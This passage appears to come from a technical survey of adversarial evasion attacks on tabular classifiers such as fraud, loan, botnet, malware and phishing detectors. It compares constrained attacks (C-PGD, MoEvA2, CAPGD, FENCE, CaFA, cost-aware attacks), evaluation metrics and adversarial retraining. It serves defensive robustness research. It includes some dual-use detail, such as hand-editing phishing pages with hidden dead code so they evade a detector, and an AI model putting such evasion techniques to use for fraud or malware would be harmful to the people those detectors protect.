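On the loans, C-PGD satisfied the rules for 61.68% of records and fooled the network on 22.03%. If these outcomes were independent, both would occur for about 13.6% of records. Both actually occurred for 9.85%, so achieving one seems to have made the other somewhat less likely. Doubling the number of steps from 1,000 to 2,000 raised that figure only to 10.75%.

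On CTU-13, the penalty method produced no feasible records, and it cut the share of records that fooled the classifier from PGD's 100% to 17.57%. The dataset's 360 constraints add many terms to the objective, each with its own gradient. Simonetto and colleagues explain that these gradients point in different and sometimes opposite directions, so their sum is a poor guide to satisfying any particular constraint or fooling the classifier.

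A feasible example must also satisfy every constraint at once. If an attack satisfied each constraint independently with a probability of 99%, it would satisfy all ten of ten constraints about 90% of the time, but all 360 of 360 constraints less than 3% of the time.

### Searching with three objectives

MoEvA2 doesn't use slopes. It is an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of altered copies of one record and improves them over many generations. It scores each candidate on three quantities, all of which should be low: the classifier's score for the malicious class, the distance from the original record, and the total penalty from the table above. The search runs as follows:

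1. Fill the population with identical copies of the original record.
2. Create new candidates by combining the feature values of two existing ones, then randomly altering some mutable features. These alterations respect rules that involve a single feature, such as its range.
3. Score all the candidates on the three objectives.
4. Keep the candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on all three. Fill any remaining places from the next-best group, favouring variety.
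5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of generations.

A final candidate counts as a success if the classifier misclassifies it, it is within the budget, and its total penalty is exactly zero.

Because the objectives are separate, the search never has to trade them off at a fixed rate. It can keep both a candidate that obeys every rule but hardly affects the classifier and one that fools the classifier but breaks a rule, then combine them later. In preliminary trials, starting the search from copies of the feasible original worked better than starting from random records.

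MoEvA2 found feasible adversarial examples for 97.48% of the loans and all of the botnet records, but the botnet records required a long search. The success rate on them was 12.92% after 100 generations and 99.48% after 500, so a tester who stopped at 100 would have concluded that the network was fairly robust.

The attack requires the constraints and the classifier's scores but no gradients, so it also works on random forests. Its success rates against them were 41.51% on LCLD, 39.30% on malware, 31.89% on web addresses and 5.41% on CTU-13. An older random-forest attack that ignores the constraints had a success rate of 8.50% on web addresses and zero on the other three datasets.

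An attack that rarely succeeds produces few examples for retraining. The CTU-13 training set contains about 1,060 botnet records, so an attack that succeeds on 5.41% of them yields fewer than 60 examples. The actual number may be smaller, because Simonetto and colleagues used only a quarter of the test budget to generate training examples (0.05 for loans and 1 for network traffic). They attacked only malicious-class training records that the model classified correctly. From each final population, they kept the candidate that the model misclassified with the highest confidence.

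### Adaptive steps, then search

C-PGD may perform poorly because gradients are useless on constrained data, or just because it follows them badly. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues tested the second explanation with CAPGD, a new version that differs from C-PGD in four ways.

The step size starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, the attack halves it if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the objective or if the best value has stopped improving. Each move also carries over a quarter of the previous one, which smooths the path. The attack runs from two starting points, the original record and a random point within the budget. After every step, a repair operator recomputes any feature that a constraint defines by an equation, such as the loan instalment.

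In tests on five network designs for tabular data with an L2 budget of 0.5, CAPGD reduced one network's accuracy on loan data from 68.3% to 0.2%, while C-PGD didn't reduce it at all. C-PGD was at a disadvantage because it had only 10 steps, compared with 1,000 in the earlier paper, but CAPGD also had only 10.

Removing the attack's new parts one at a time shows how much each contributes. On the loan data, the full attack reduced the accuracy of TabTransformer, another of the five designs, to 27.1%. Accuracy was 44.4% without the adaptive step size, 38.3% without the repair operator, and 38.0% without either one of the two starting points. The repair operator made no noticeable difference on web addresses or intensive-care records, probably because their constraints seldom define one feature by an equation.

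CAPGD's improved gradient steps solved much of the problem for loan data. On CTU-13, which has hundreds of constraints, CAPGD still found no feasible adversarial examples against any of the five networks, and running more steps did not help.

The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then runs MoEvA2 on the records where CAPGD failed. It checks whether each output is misclassified, is within the distance budget and satisfies the constraints. The distance check is necessary because CAPGD repairs a record after pulling it back inside the budget, and the repair can push it out again.

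The two attacks succeed on different records. Against the VIME network, CAPGD reduced accuracy on loans to 2.6% and MoEvA2 reduced it to 24.1%, but against TabTransformer MoEvA2 was stronger, reducing accuracy to 10.7% compared with 27.1% for CAPGD. Running CAPGD first also saves time. On the network that CAPGD had reduced to 0.2% accuracy, CAPGD alone took 1 second, MoEvA2 took 50 seconds and CAA took 10 seconds. But on CTU-13, running CAPGD first didn't help, and CAA took slightly longer than MoEvA2 alone.

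MoEvA2's perfect score on CTU-13 came from a single network, and in these experiments the result did not extend to every model design. With 1,000 generations, CAA's search stage reduced the accuracy of two other designs to zero, but TabTransformer and STG stayed robust.

### Moving linked features together

FENCE, an attack by Alesia Chernikova and Alina Oprea, shows that gradients can work on botnet traffic if the attack never leaves the feasible set. It groups features that share constraints into families. For example, the number of bytes, the number of connections and the bytes per connection form a family, because the first is the product of the other two. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe one iteration as follows:

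1. Find the feature with the steepest slope, which becomes the representative of its family.
2. Change the representative by an amount δ.
3. Recompute the other members of the family from δ and the constraints.
4. Use a binary search to choose δ so that the total change stays within the budget.

If FENCE adds connections and holds the bytes per connection fixed, for instance, it raises the total bytes to match. PGD would change all three independently. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that all of FENCE's records satisfied the CTU-13 constraints, while none of PGD's did. With an L2 budget of 12, FENCE fooled undefended networks on every record from the Neris botnet, about 29% from Virut and 15% from Rbot.

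The drawback is that someone has to write update rules for every family in each domain, whereas C-PGD and MoEvA2 need only the constraints themselves. Simonetto and colleagues judged the published code too closely tied to botnet data to reuse elsewhere. The method is also less suited to overlapping constraints than to families that depend on one leading feature, because an update that satisfies one constraint may break another.

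### Rules mined from the data

All of these attacks require constraints that someone has already written down. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts them automatically from the training data, in the form of denial constraints, a tool from database research. Each denial constraint lists comparisons between two records that cannot all be true at once.

One dataset, on a bank's marketing calls, records how many times the bank had contacted each client before and the outcome of the last campaign. A denial constraint could forbid any two records with the same number of earlier contacts but different outcomes. That is too strict in general, so CaFA fixes one of the two records to a suitable client from the training data. If this client had no earlier contacts and an "unknown" outcome, the constraint becomes the sensible rule that anyone with no earlier contacts must have an unknown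 outcome.

The mining program tolerates violations of up to 1%, so one faulty record doesn't eliminate a good rule. A ranking then selects the constraints to use. The attack itself has two stages.

The first stage is TabPGD, a version of PGD for tables. It scales each step to the range of the feature, rounds whole-number features, and switches categories only as a whole, choosing the category with the largest accumulated gradient. An optional extension runs TabPGD repeatedly, each time freezing the feature that matters least, so the final record differs from the original in few features. The second stage uses a solver to enforce the mined constraints. It keeps most of the altered record fixed and lets the solver change as few features as possible, beginning with those that appear in the fewest constraints.

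A solver had ruined PGD's outputs in the 2021 experiments, but it did much less damage to TabPGD's. On a dataset of phishing pages, TabPGD fooled a standard neural network on 99.8% of records, and 19.4% of its outputs satisfied the mined constraints. After the solver stage, 78.5% still fooled the network and 88.5% satisfied the constraints. The solver had less to fix, so it had fewer chances to undo the attack. The table shows the percentage of records for which each attack both fooled the network and satisfied the constraints.

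| Attack | Phishing pages | Bank marketing | Income level |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPGD, then solver | 67.0 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| PGD, then solver | 2.3 | 14.1 | 8.5 |
| C-PGD | 3.4 | 10.9 | 25.4 |
| MoEvA2 | 43.5 | 8.8 | 20.5 |

These percentages are not comparable with those for LCLD or CTU-13, because "feasible" here means satisfying about 5,000 mined constraints, which are only approximately correct. On the bank data, these constraints rejected 11.7% of genuine test records as infeasible. Ben-Tov and colleagues also corrupted genuine records by breaking rules they knew to be true, and the mined constraints rejected 75.1% of the corrupted records. A set of 3.5 million constraints rejected all of the corrupted records, but also 85.6% of the genuine ones.

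To test whether real phishing pages could be made to match the attack's outputs, Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to edit 11 of them by hand. For one page, this meant making the web address one character longer with one digit fewer, and adding a function that sends form data by email. They put the function in code that never runs, and the page looked the same and evaded the detector. They succeeded in altering about 55% of the pages.

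TabPGD matched this success rate without the mined constraints, provided that it changed few features. The mining had found obvious rules, such as that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler relations between the proportions of different kinds of links. For a developer with no written constraints, changing as few features as possible may be a reasonable substitute, though the test covered only 11 pages.

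CaFA also casts doubt on an earlier finding by Ryan Sheatsley and colleagues that mined constraints of a simpler type made models considerably harder to attack. They reported an attack success rate of 60% on phishing data, but Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6% with the same type of constraint, so some of the apparent robustness had come from weak attacks.

### Budgets in money

Distance is a poor measure of what an attack would cost a fraudster. Raising a transaction from $200 to $2,000 is a large change that may cost nothing, while a small change to an account's age may require buying an older account. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) therefore replaces the distance limit with a limit on the attacker's spending. Each change to a feature has a price, which may differ between increases and decreases, and the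 cost of an attack is the sum of these prices.

The budget can also depend on the reward. If a successful attack with record x earns the attacker g(x), and the attacker wants a profit of at least τ, the most they will spend is

$$\varepsilon(x) = g(x) - \tau .$$

Under this approach, an attacker can justify a more expensive attack for a $2,000 fraudulent transaction than for a $200 one. The altered record doesn't have to keep its true class, since the attacker cares only about getting it accepted, so its original label may be wrong for training.

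The attack treats every possible record as a point in a network and links records that differ in one feature. From the current record, it tries each affordable change and picks the one that most raises the score for the attacker's preferred class per dollar. It repeats this until the classifier's prediction changes or the budget runs out. Numerical features are restricted to values on a grid, which keeps the number of options manageable, but the search can miss a cheaper attack that uses a value between two grid points.

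This greedy method usually finds the cheapest attack or one close to it. The median cost equaled the true minimum and the average was 1.8 times the minimum, although a few attacks cost more than 100 times the minimum. Against an undefended payment-fraud detection network, an attacker could turn nearly every record into a successful attack, with an average profit of $125.

Finding each example takes thousands of model queries and can take seconds, which is too slow for adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues make the search fast enough with two relaxations. The first lets categorical features take fractional values and treats every change to a feature as costing the same as the cheapest one. If changing to one type of payment card costs $20 and changing to another costs $50, both count as $20. The second replaces the set of records the attacker can afford with a larger convex region, the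 points whose weighted L1 distance (the weighted sum of the absolute changes) is within a fixed limit. Moving a point back into this region is quick, so ordinary PGD can search it.

The region contains every record within the attacker's budget, along with many that exceed it and some that don't exist, such as mixtures of two card types. Training therefore uses infeasible examples on purpose, to cover all the feasible ones. This makes the model somewhat more cautious than necessary, like the linear classifier that learned to rely less on a feature no attacker could change.

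The method doesn't handle relations between features. Kireev and colleagues modified only features that don't depend on each other, so the method would need more work to handle the loan instalment formula or the constraints in CTU-13.

### Time per example and the size of the training set

Generators that edit real programs or texts repeatedly make an edit, recompute the features, query the classifier and keep the most promising versions. Malware generators must also check that the edited file still works by running it in an isolated virtual machine, where it can't infect the researcher's computer.

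Dyrmishi and colleagues measured the average time per example for several attacks. DeepWordBug, the fastest of the text attacks, misspells words, while PWWS and TextFooler replace them with synonyms.

| Data | Cheap attack | Realistic attack | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug, 0.15 s | PWWS, 0.57 s | 3.8 times |
| Text | DeepWordBug, 0.15 s | TextFooler, 0.7 s | 4.7 times |
| Botnet traffic | PGD, 0.12 s | FENCE, 0.95 s | 7.9 times |
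| Malware | PGD, 0.002 s | AIMED, 45.3 s | 22,650 times |

A slowdown of four to eight times is inconvenient, but one of 22,650 times limits what a developer can train on. AIMED is so slow that Dyrmishi and colleagues used only 1,500 malware programs to generate their retraining examples, and attacking these takes about 19 hours. Attacks that work with feature vectors instead of files can also be slow. MoEvA2 needed 36 seconds per example on the same data, and its outputs may not correspond to any working program.

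Adversarial training needs even faster attacks. Ben-Tov and colleagues found CaFA roughly as fast as PGD in timing tests, but warn that running it on each batch might make training infeasible. Simonetto and colleagues trained the hardened networks in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* with plain PGD and used CAA only to test them.

When retraining on tabular data, a developer can save time as CAA does, by running the slower search only on records where the faster one fails. This shortcut is harder to use for malware, because a gradient attack produces only a list of features, not a program.

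## Measuring robustness when attacks must be feasible

Attacks often produce impossible records, and an attack's measured success can depend heavily on how the tester counts them. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked boosted trees that detect network intrusions from four features. They used HopSkipJump, a black-box attack that needs only the model's final classes. It changed the model's answer on 81.8% of 1,000 records, but it treated category columns as ordinary numbers, and columns that can only contain 0 or 1 reached values above 247,000. The success rate fell to 0.12% when they gave implausible records very little weight, and to 42.9% when they instead corrected the categories and whole numbers in the attack's output.

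Another attack, A2PM, changed 89.2% of the model's answers under the same rules. The model was therefore very easy to fool, and the first figure of 81.8% was roughly right only by chance.

### The basic measures

Suppose a detector correctly flags 800 of 1,000 fraudulent transactions. A tester attacks those 800 and gets one altered record for each, all within the budget. Of these, 400 fool the detector, 200 satisfy all the constraints, and 100 do both. The same test then supports all of these percentages:

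| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate | 400 / 800 | 50% |
| Constraint satisfaction rate | 200 / 800 | 25% |
| Feasible success rate | 100 / 800 | 12.5% |
| Feasible share of the misclassified records | 100 / 400 | 25% |
| Misclassified share of the feasible records | 100 / 200 | 50% |
| Robust accuracy on the attacked records | 700 / 800 | 87.5% |
| Robust accuracy on all fraudulent records | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |

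The misclassification rate does not account for the constraints, so an attack can score 100% with records that no system would accept, as PGD did on botnet traffic. Silva and colleagues use a looser version, the share of predictions that the attack changes. A tester can compute this without knowing the true classes, but it also counts changes that correct the model's mistakes.

The constraint satisfaction rate has the opposite weakness. The original record already satisfies the rules, so an attack that changes nothing would score 100%.

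An attack counts toward the feasible success rate only if the same altered record fools the model and satisfies the rules. This matters when an attack returns many candidates, because one may fool the model while another satisfies the rules. When Simonetto and colleagues ran MoEvA2 against a random forest for malware, it found candidates that obeyed the rules and candidates that fooled the forest for every program, but only 39.30% of the programs had a candidate that did both. Reporting only the first two rates would have suggested that the attack always succeeded.

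Robust accuracy describes the same test from the defender's side. In the notation of the first section, it is

$$\Pr\big[\,H(x+\delta)=y \;\text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon \text{ and } x+\delta\in\mathcal{X}_\Omega\,\big].$$

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this definition, without the feasibility condition. For most models, testers cannot check every δ, so they count a record as robust if a particular attack fails on it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a better attack can only lower it.

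### Which records to attack

Testers usually attack only malicious records that the model classifies correctly, since a fraudster doesn't need to alter a transaction that already passes. Bostani and colleagues start their attacks from 1,000 malicious Android apps that the detector catches. In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto and colleagues also attack only correctly classified records from the critical class, and they count an infeasible output as a failed attack.

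When all the test records are malicious, robust accuracy is the share of them that the model still catches under attack, so it does not measure false alarms. In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto and colleagues trained one network on adversarial examples and synthetic loans. Its robust accuracy on the loan data was 100% because it predicted that every borrower would default, but it was right about only 20.1% of all loans.

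Attacking only correctly classified records can also distort a comparison between two models, because the models are then tested on different records. Suppose an undefended detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files and still catches 540 under attack, while a hardened one catches 600 and still catches 540 under attack. Measured on the files each model originally caught, robust accuracy is 60% for the undefended detector and 90% for the hardened one. Measured on all 1,000 files, it is 54% for both, and the hardened detector misses 300 more unaltered files.

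Some studies divide by the number of feasible outputs, which can produce stranger results. Yadav and colleagues used CaFA to attack neural networks and kernel machines, which classify a record by its similarity to training records. They calculated accuracy only on the altered records that satisfied the mined constraints. On the bank marketing data, a neural network's accuracy rose from 87.8% on unaltered records to 90.3% on the feasible records from the attack's first stage.

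For one kernel machine, the same figure rose from 89.5% to 90.5% and then 91.9% as the budget increased. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget still allows every change that a smaller one does. But the set of records that pass the constraint check changes with the budget, and those records may be unusually easy to classify.

### When the malicious class is rare

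Accuracy is nearly useless when fraud is rare. In one of the card datasets that Zeng and colleagues use, 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent, so a model that never flags any is 99.83% accurate. They rely mainly on PR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold for flagging a transaction varies. Precision is the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent transactions that are flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but usually makes a larger share of the flags false. A perfect model scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of fraud in the data, here 0.0017.

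Robust PR-AUC is PR-AUC calculated on attacked records. It measures how well the model ranks records rather than the decisions it makes at a particular threshold. On that card dataset, the attack lowered a neural network's average PR-AUC from 0.683 to 0.598 without changing any of its decisions. But the dataset has so few fraudulent transactions that the scores varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.189 and 0.262.

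PR-AUC also has a minimum above zero. A fifth of the loans in LCLD end in default, so a random ranking scores 0.20, and the worst ranking, with every defaulted loan below every repaid one, scores about 0.11. Once an attack has produced that ranking, the score can't fall any further. The score also doesn't depend on whether the altered records are feasible, unless the tester enforces that separately.

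### Four ways to run the same attack

Zeng and colleagues published FraudBench in August 2026 to isolate the effect of the testing protocol. They keep the data, model, budget and random seed fixed, and change only how the test handles constraints and the attacker's capabilities. The main experiments run CAPGD for ten steps against a small neural network. Each step of the full procedure works as follows:

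1. Compute a change to the record that should raise the model's loss.
2. Apply the mutability mask, which sets the change to zero for every feature the attacker can't control.
3. Add the change and bring the record back within the budget.
4. Project the record onto some of the constraints. For a loan, this means recomputing the instalment from the amount, interest rate and term. For a card transaction, it means setting the largest column in each one-hot group to 1 and the others to 0.

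After the last step, a checker determines whether the model's answer has changed, which they call a flip, and whether the record satisfies all the constraints. The four protocols use different parts of this procedure:

- The unconstrained attack uses only steps 1 and 3 and keeps every output.
- Filtering takes those same outputs and discards the infeasible ones.
- Projection uses steps 1, 3 and 4, so the attack repairs the record as it goes.
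- Projection with a mask uses all four steps.

The table shows the results for LCLD and for IEEE-CIS, a dataset of online card transactions of which 3.5% are fraudulent. The counts are averages over three training runs.

| Protocol | LCLD: PR-AUC | LCLD: feasible flips | IEEE-CIS: PR-AUC | IEEE-CIS: feasible flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.308 | – | 0.433 | – |
| Unconstrained | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.075 | 0 |
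| Filtering | 0.306 | 3.7 | 0.433 | 0 |
| Projection | 0.105 | 2,071.0 | 0.079 | 93.7 |
| Projection with mask | 0.105 | 2,832.3 | 0.412 | 4.3 |

Filtering measures how often an attack that does not enforce the rules happens to satisfy them. On the loan data this almost never happens, because the attack changes the instalment independently of the other three terms in the instalment formula. A tester who relied on filtering alone would find 3.7 feasible flips and a PR-AUC almost as high as without an attack. When the attack enforces the rules from the start, the same network has 2,832.3 feasible flips under the same nominal budget.

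PR-AUC on LCLD would not have shown this. It is 0.105 for the unconstrained attack and for both versions with projection, because all three make the model's ranking as bad as it can be. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend reporting PR-AUC together with feasibility and the number of feasible flips.

The projection has two weaknesses. Like CAPGD's repair operator, it can push a record back outside the budget, and here the distance isn't checked afterwards. The budget of 0.1 is also too small to change a one-hot category, so choosing the largest column always restores the original category. Projection therefore makes the card transactions valid partly by cancelling every attempted category change, and these counts may understate how well a fraudster could do by using a different type of card.

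### Why the mask works in opposite directions

The mask cuts the number of feasible flips from 93.7 to 4.3 on IEEE-CIS but raises it from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3 on LCLD, even though restricting an attacker should make attacks harder. The increase is possible because the number of feasible flips is the total number of flips multiplied by the share that are feasible. Zeng and colleagues report that share, so dividing the number of feasible flips by it gives the approximate total.

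| Dataset and protocol | All flips | Feasible share | Feasible flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, projection | about 2,829 | 73.2% | 2,071.0 |
| LCLD, projection with mask | 2,832.3 | 100% | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS, projection | about 198 | 47.4% | 93.7 |
| IEEE-CIS, projection with mask | 4.3 | 100% | 4.3 |

On the loans, the mask hardly changes the total number of flips, because changing the features a borrower controls is enough to fool the network. But the mask makes every flip feasible. Without it, the attack can still break some rules, such as the one that open accounts can't outnumber total accounts, because the projection repairs only the instalment formula. The mask probably prevents this by freezing the credit-bureau features that these rules involve.

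On the card transactions, the mask also makes every flip feasible, but it eliminates nearly all of them, because the network relies mostly on features that Zeng and colleagues assume a fraudster can't change. The effect of a mask therefore depends on how much the features attackers control overlap with those that drive the model's predictions, and on whether the list of mutable features is right. Zeng and colleagues describe their mask for IEEE-CIS as conservative, and many of that dataset's features are opaque, so a fraudster with more control than they assume would find more than 4.3 flips.

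A third dataset, Sparkov, contains simulated card transactions. The unconstrained attack reduces PR-AUC from 0.626 to 0.005 but produces no feasible flips. With projection, the attack produces 17 feasible flips, and the mask reduces this to 13. Both the damage to the ranking and the effect of the mask are therefore modest once the attack satisfies the constraints.

### How the protocol changes the winner

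The protocol can also change which model a bank would choose. Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack to compare the neural network with boosted trees (XGBoost) and with an ensemble that averages the predictions of both and a logistic regression. On IEEE-CIS, the order reverses completely:

| Model | PR-AUC, unconstrained | PR-AUC, filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.109 | 0.432 |
| Ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 |
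| Boosted trees | 0.037 | 0.548 |

On LCLD, boosted trees are best under the unconstrained attack, with 0.179 against 0.139 for the ensemble. After filtering, the ensemble is slightly ahead, with 0.367 against 0.360. On Sparkov, boosted trees rank first under both protocols, but the other two models swap second and third place.

Neither ranking is a good guide to which model would best resist a real fraudster. The unconstrained ranking measures resistance to attacks that include impossible transactions. The filtered ranking mostly reflects performance without an attack, since the neural network's 0.432 is practically the same as its clean score of 0.433. Zeng and colleagues did not run Square Attack with projection or a mask, so they have no ranking of the three models against an attacker limited to feasible transactions.

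In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto and colleagues tested each network with an unconstrained attack and with CAA, which searches for feasible records. They counted infeasible outputs as failed attacks in both tests, so the unconstrained test works like running an ordinary attack and discarding the infeasible records. On the loan data, an undefended TabTransformer was 69.5% accurate both without an attack and under the unconstrained attack, but only 7.9% accurate under CAA.

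The unconstrained test can also lead a developer to choose a model that is far easier to fool with feasible attacks. On web addresses, the undefended RLN network had a robust accuracy of 90.1% under the unconstrained test, compared with 59.6% for the STG network. Under CAA, RLN fell to 10.8%, while STG scored 58.0%.

Under standard training, the correlation across models between robustness to unconstrained attacks and robustness to constrained ones is 0.15 on the loan data, which could easily be chance, and 0.62 on the intensive-care data. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that the two are unrelated, which fits the loan data but is too strong for the intensive-care data. Adversarial training raises the correlations to 0.76 and 0.91. But we can learn little about attacks from the loan correlations, because the unconstrained attack almost never succeeds on that data. A model's score under that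 attack is practically its clean accuracy, whose correlation with robustness to constrained attacks is also 0.15 before adversarial training and 0.76 after.

### Absolute and relative gain

To measure what hardening achieved, a tester has to subtract the robustness that the model already had. Bostani and colleagues write $R_v$ for the robust accuracy of the undefended model and $R_h$ for that of the hardened one, both in percent and under the same attack and budget. The absolute gain is

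$$R_{AT} = R_h - R_v ,$$

and the relative gain divides this by the room that was left for improvement:

$$R_{rel} = \frac{R_h - R_v}{100 - R_v}\times 100 .$$

Suppose hardening raises one model from 60% to 80% and another from 0% to 50%. The absolute gains are 20 and 50 points, but the relative gains are the same:

$$\frac{80-60}{100-60} = \frac{20}{40} = 50\%, \qquad \frac{50-0}{100-0} = \frac{50}{100} = 50\% .$$

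If the test includes only records that the undefended model classifies correctly, $100 - R_v$ is the attack's success rate before hardening. The relative gain is then the proportion by which hardening reduces that rate. In the example, hardening halves the rate for both models, from 40% to 20% for one and from 100% to 50% for the other.

Bostani and colleagues use relative gain to compare training methods across models that start with different levels of robustness. It is less useful for deciding what to deploy, since an attacker still succeeds half the time against the second model and a fifth of the time against the first. It also becomes unstable when robustness is close to 100%. An improvement from 98% to 99% is another 50% relative gain, but on a test set of 1,000 records it is a difference of ten. And if the test includes records that the undefended model already gets wrong, the denominator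 includes errors that attacks did not cause.

The formula gives very different gains for different attacks in the experiments of Simonetto and colleagues. Retraining on feasible loan records reduced C-PGD's success rate from 9.85% to 2.70%, a relative gain of about 73%. MoEvA2's success rate fell only from 97.48% to 85.20%, a relative gain of about 13%. A report that included only C-PGD would make retraining look like a good defence for this model.

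### Testing the hardened model

For a fair test, the tester should run the attack again from the original records, using the hardened model's gradients or scores. The old adversarial examples may miss the hardened model's new weaknesses, as in the linear example.

The attack should also be adaptive, meaning that it is designed with knowledge of the defence to get around it. Plain retraining produces an ordinary classifier, so an attack with full access to the new model is already largely adaptive. The attack needs more work if the developer adds other components. For example, one defence in FraudBench cuts off any value more than three standard deviations from the average. An attacker who doesn't know about this filter may waste effort on changes it removes, so an adaptive attack treats the filter as part of the model.

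An attack with full access to a model can fail even if the model isn't robust. One cause is gradient masking, where the model's gradients become uninformative but its predictions remain easy to change. Yadav and colleagues found a clear case on images of handwritten characters. At one attack budget, a type of kernel classifier had a robust accuracy of 84.62% against PGD but only 30.12% against SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. SPSA has less information than PGD and shouldn't do better, so a result like this suggests that the gradient attack isn't working properly. Tree ensembles pose a similar problem for attacks that estimate gradients from tiny changes to the input.

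At least one test attack should differ from the attack used in training. Bostani and colleagues hardened a neural network with PK-Greedy, which edits Android apps using full knowledge of the detector. The network reached 63.6% against PK-Greedy but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid, which edits apps without knowledge of the detector's internals. The two attacks use different edits, so they expose different weaknesses. For real programs, the attack that uses the most knowledge of the model is not necessarily the most dangerous.

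Averaging the results of several attacks overstates robustness, because an attacker would choose the method that works. Silva and colleagues combine targeted success, changed answers and lost accuracy into a robustness score from 0 to 100. Their intrusion detector scored 65, which they label "robust", when they averaged over the attacks that followed their rules. It scored 13, or "not robust", when they used only the most effective attack for each goal. One of the averaged attacks had never succeeded, so including it raised the score.

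An even stricter method is to count a record as robust only if every attack fails on it. If one attack fools the model on 40% of the records and another fools it on a different 30%, the best single attack succeeds on 40%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 70%. CAA combines its two attacks this way.

The attack also needs enough steps, as MoEvA2's slow start on botnet records showed. A tester can increase the number of steps until the success rate levels off. Simonetto and colleagues do this for their hardened networks, raising the gradient steps from 10 to as many as 100 and the search generations from 100 to as many as 1,000.

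Finally, a result at a single budget can be a fluke. Bostani and colleagues hardened decision trees for up to 50, 55 or 60 feature changes and tested each against PK-Greedy with the matching limit. Robust accuracy was 58.1%, 18.8% and 49.2% respectively, so testing only one setting could have made the method look much better or worse. Randomness in training can also cause differences, so they recommend fixing the random seeds when comparing settings.

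Evaluations should include attack budgets larger than the training budget, since attackers need not stay within it. On web addresses, an adversarially trained TabNet had a robust accuracy of 91.8% at the standard L2 budget of 0.5. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the budget to 5, robust accuracy fell to zero. A version also trained on synthetic data stayed above 40%, which matters if attackers can easily make large changes.

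Very large budgets also help to check the attack. If an attacker can change everything, a working attack should turn almost any record into one that the model accepts. On constrained data, a model may withstand even a working attack because it relies on immutable features. The tester can check for this by making those features mutable for one run and keeping the budget very large. If the attack still fails, the attack is probably faulty.

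## Why new defences are compared with adversarial retraining

A robust accuracy of 60% is good if existing methods reach only 20% under the same attack, but poor if they reach 70%, so researchers compare a new defence with an established one. For constrained data, this is usually adversarial retraining. Its reputation comes largely from image research, where the closely related method of adversarial training remained effective against attacks that defeated most other defences.

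### How the method became the standard

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first proposed adversarial retraining in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, mainly to reduce errors on ordinary inputs rather than to improve security. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits, mixing a pool of adversarial examples into the training data and repeatedly replacing some of them with new ones. The test error on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with only a penalty on large weights. But their attack solved a slow optimisation problem for each example, which made larger experiments impractical.

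Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the examples cheap. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every feature by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Training gave ordinary and altered digits equal weight, and generated the altered ones from the current network. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. However, altered digits made for the original network caused slightly more errors on the retrained network (19.6%) than those made for the retrained network itself (17.9%). This suggests that generating altered digits with a single gradient step missed some of the retrained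 network's weaknesses.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the single step with PGD and used the min-max objective to define a robust model. If the worst-case loss is close to zero for every input, no permitted change can fool the network. PGD might not find the worst case, so the researchers tested it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were all similar, so they conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients. Their evidence came from images, and on constrained data MoEvA2 often succeeds where gradient attacks fail.

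*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reported that, under the strongest white-box attacks it tested, its networks were more than 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The paper also invited other researchers to attack the networks.

Few other defences held up as well as adversarial retraining. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year by the machine-learning conference ICLR. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The researchers could not refute the results of Mądry and colleagues, whose adversarially retrained CIFAR-10 network kept an accuracy of 47% under attack.

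Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more defences published at major conferences. The developers of nearly all of them had tried adaptive attacks, but had often reused an attack designed for another defence. Most of the thirteen added no robustness. Adversarial training became the baseline partly because few other defences had withstood attack.

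Image researchers compare models on public leaderboards such as RobustBench, which runs the same set of automatic attacks on every model. These leaderboards are a useful minimum test, but Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, but scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs and does not protect against other kinds of attack. The paper also finds no defence that is scalable, provides provable guarantees and is robust in practice.

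All of this evidence concerns adversarial training, which generates new adversarial examples throughout training. Studies of tabular and malware data often use a single round of retraining instead, and that simpler method hasn't passed the same tests.

### Practical reasons

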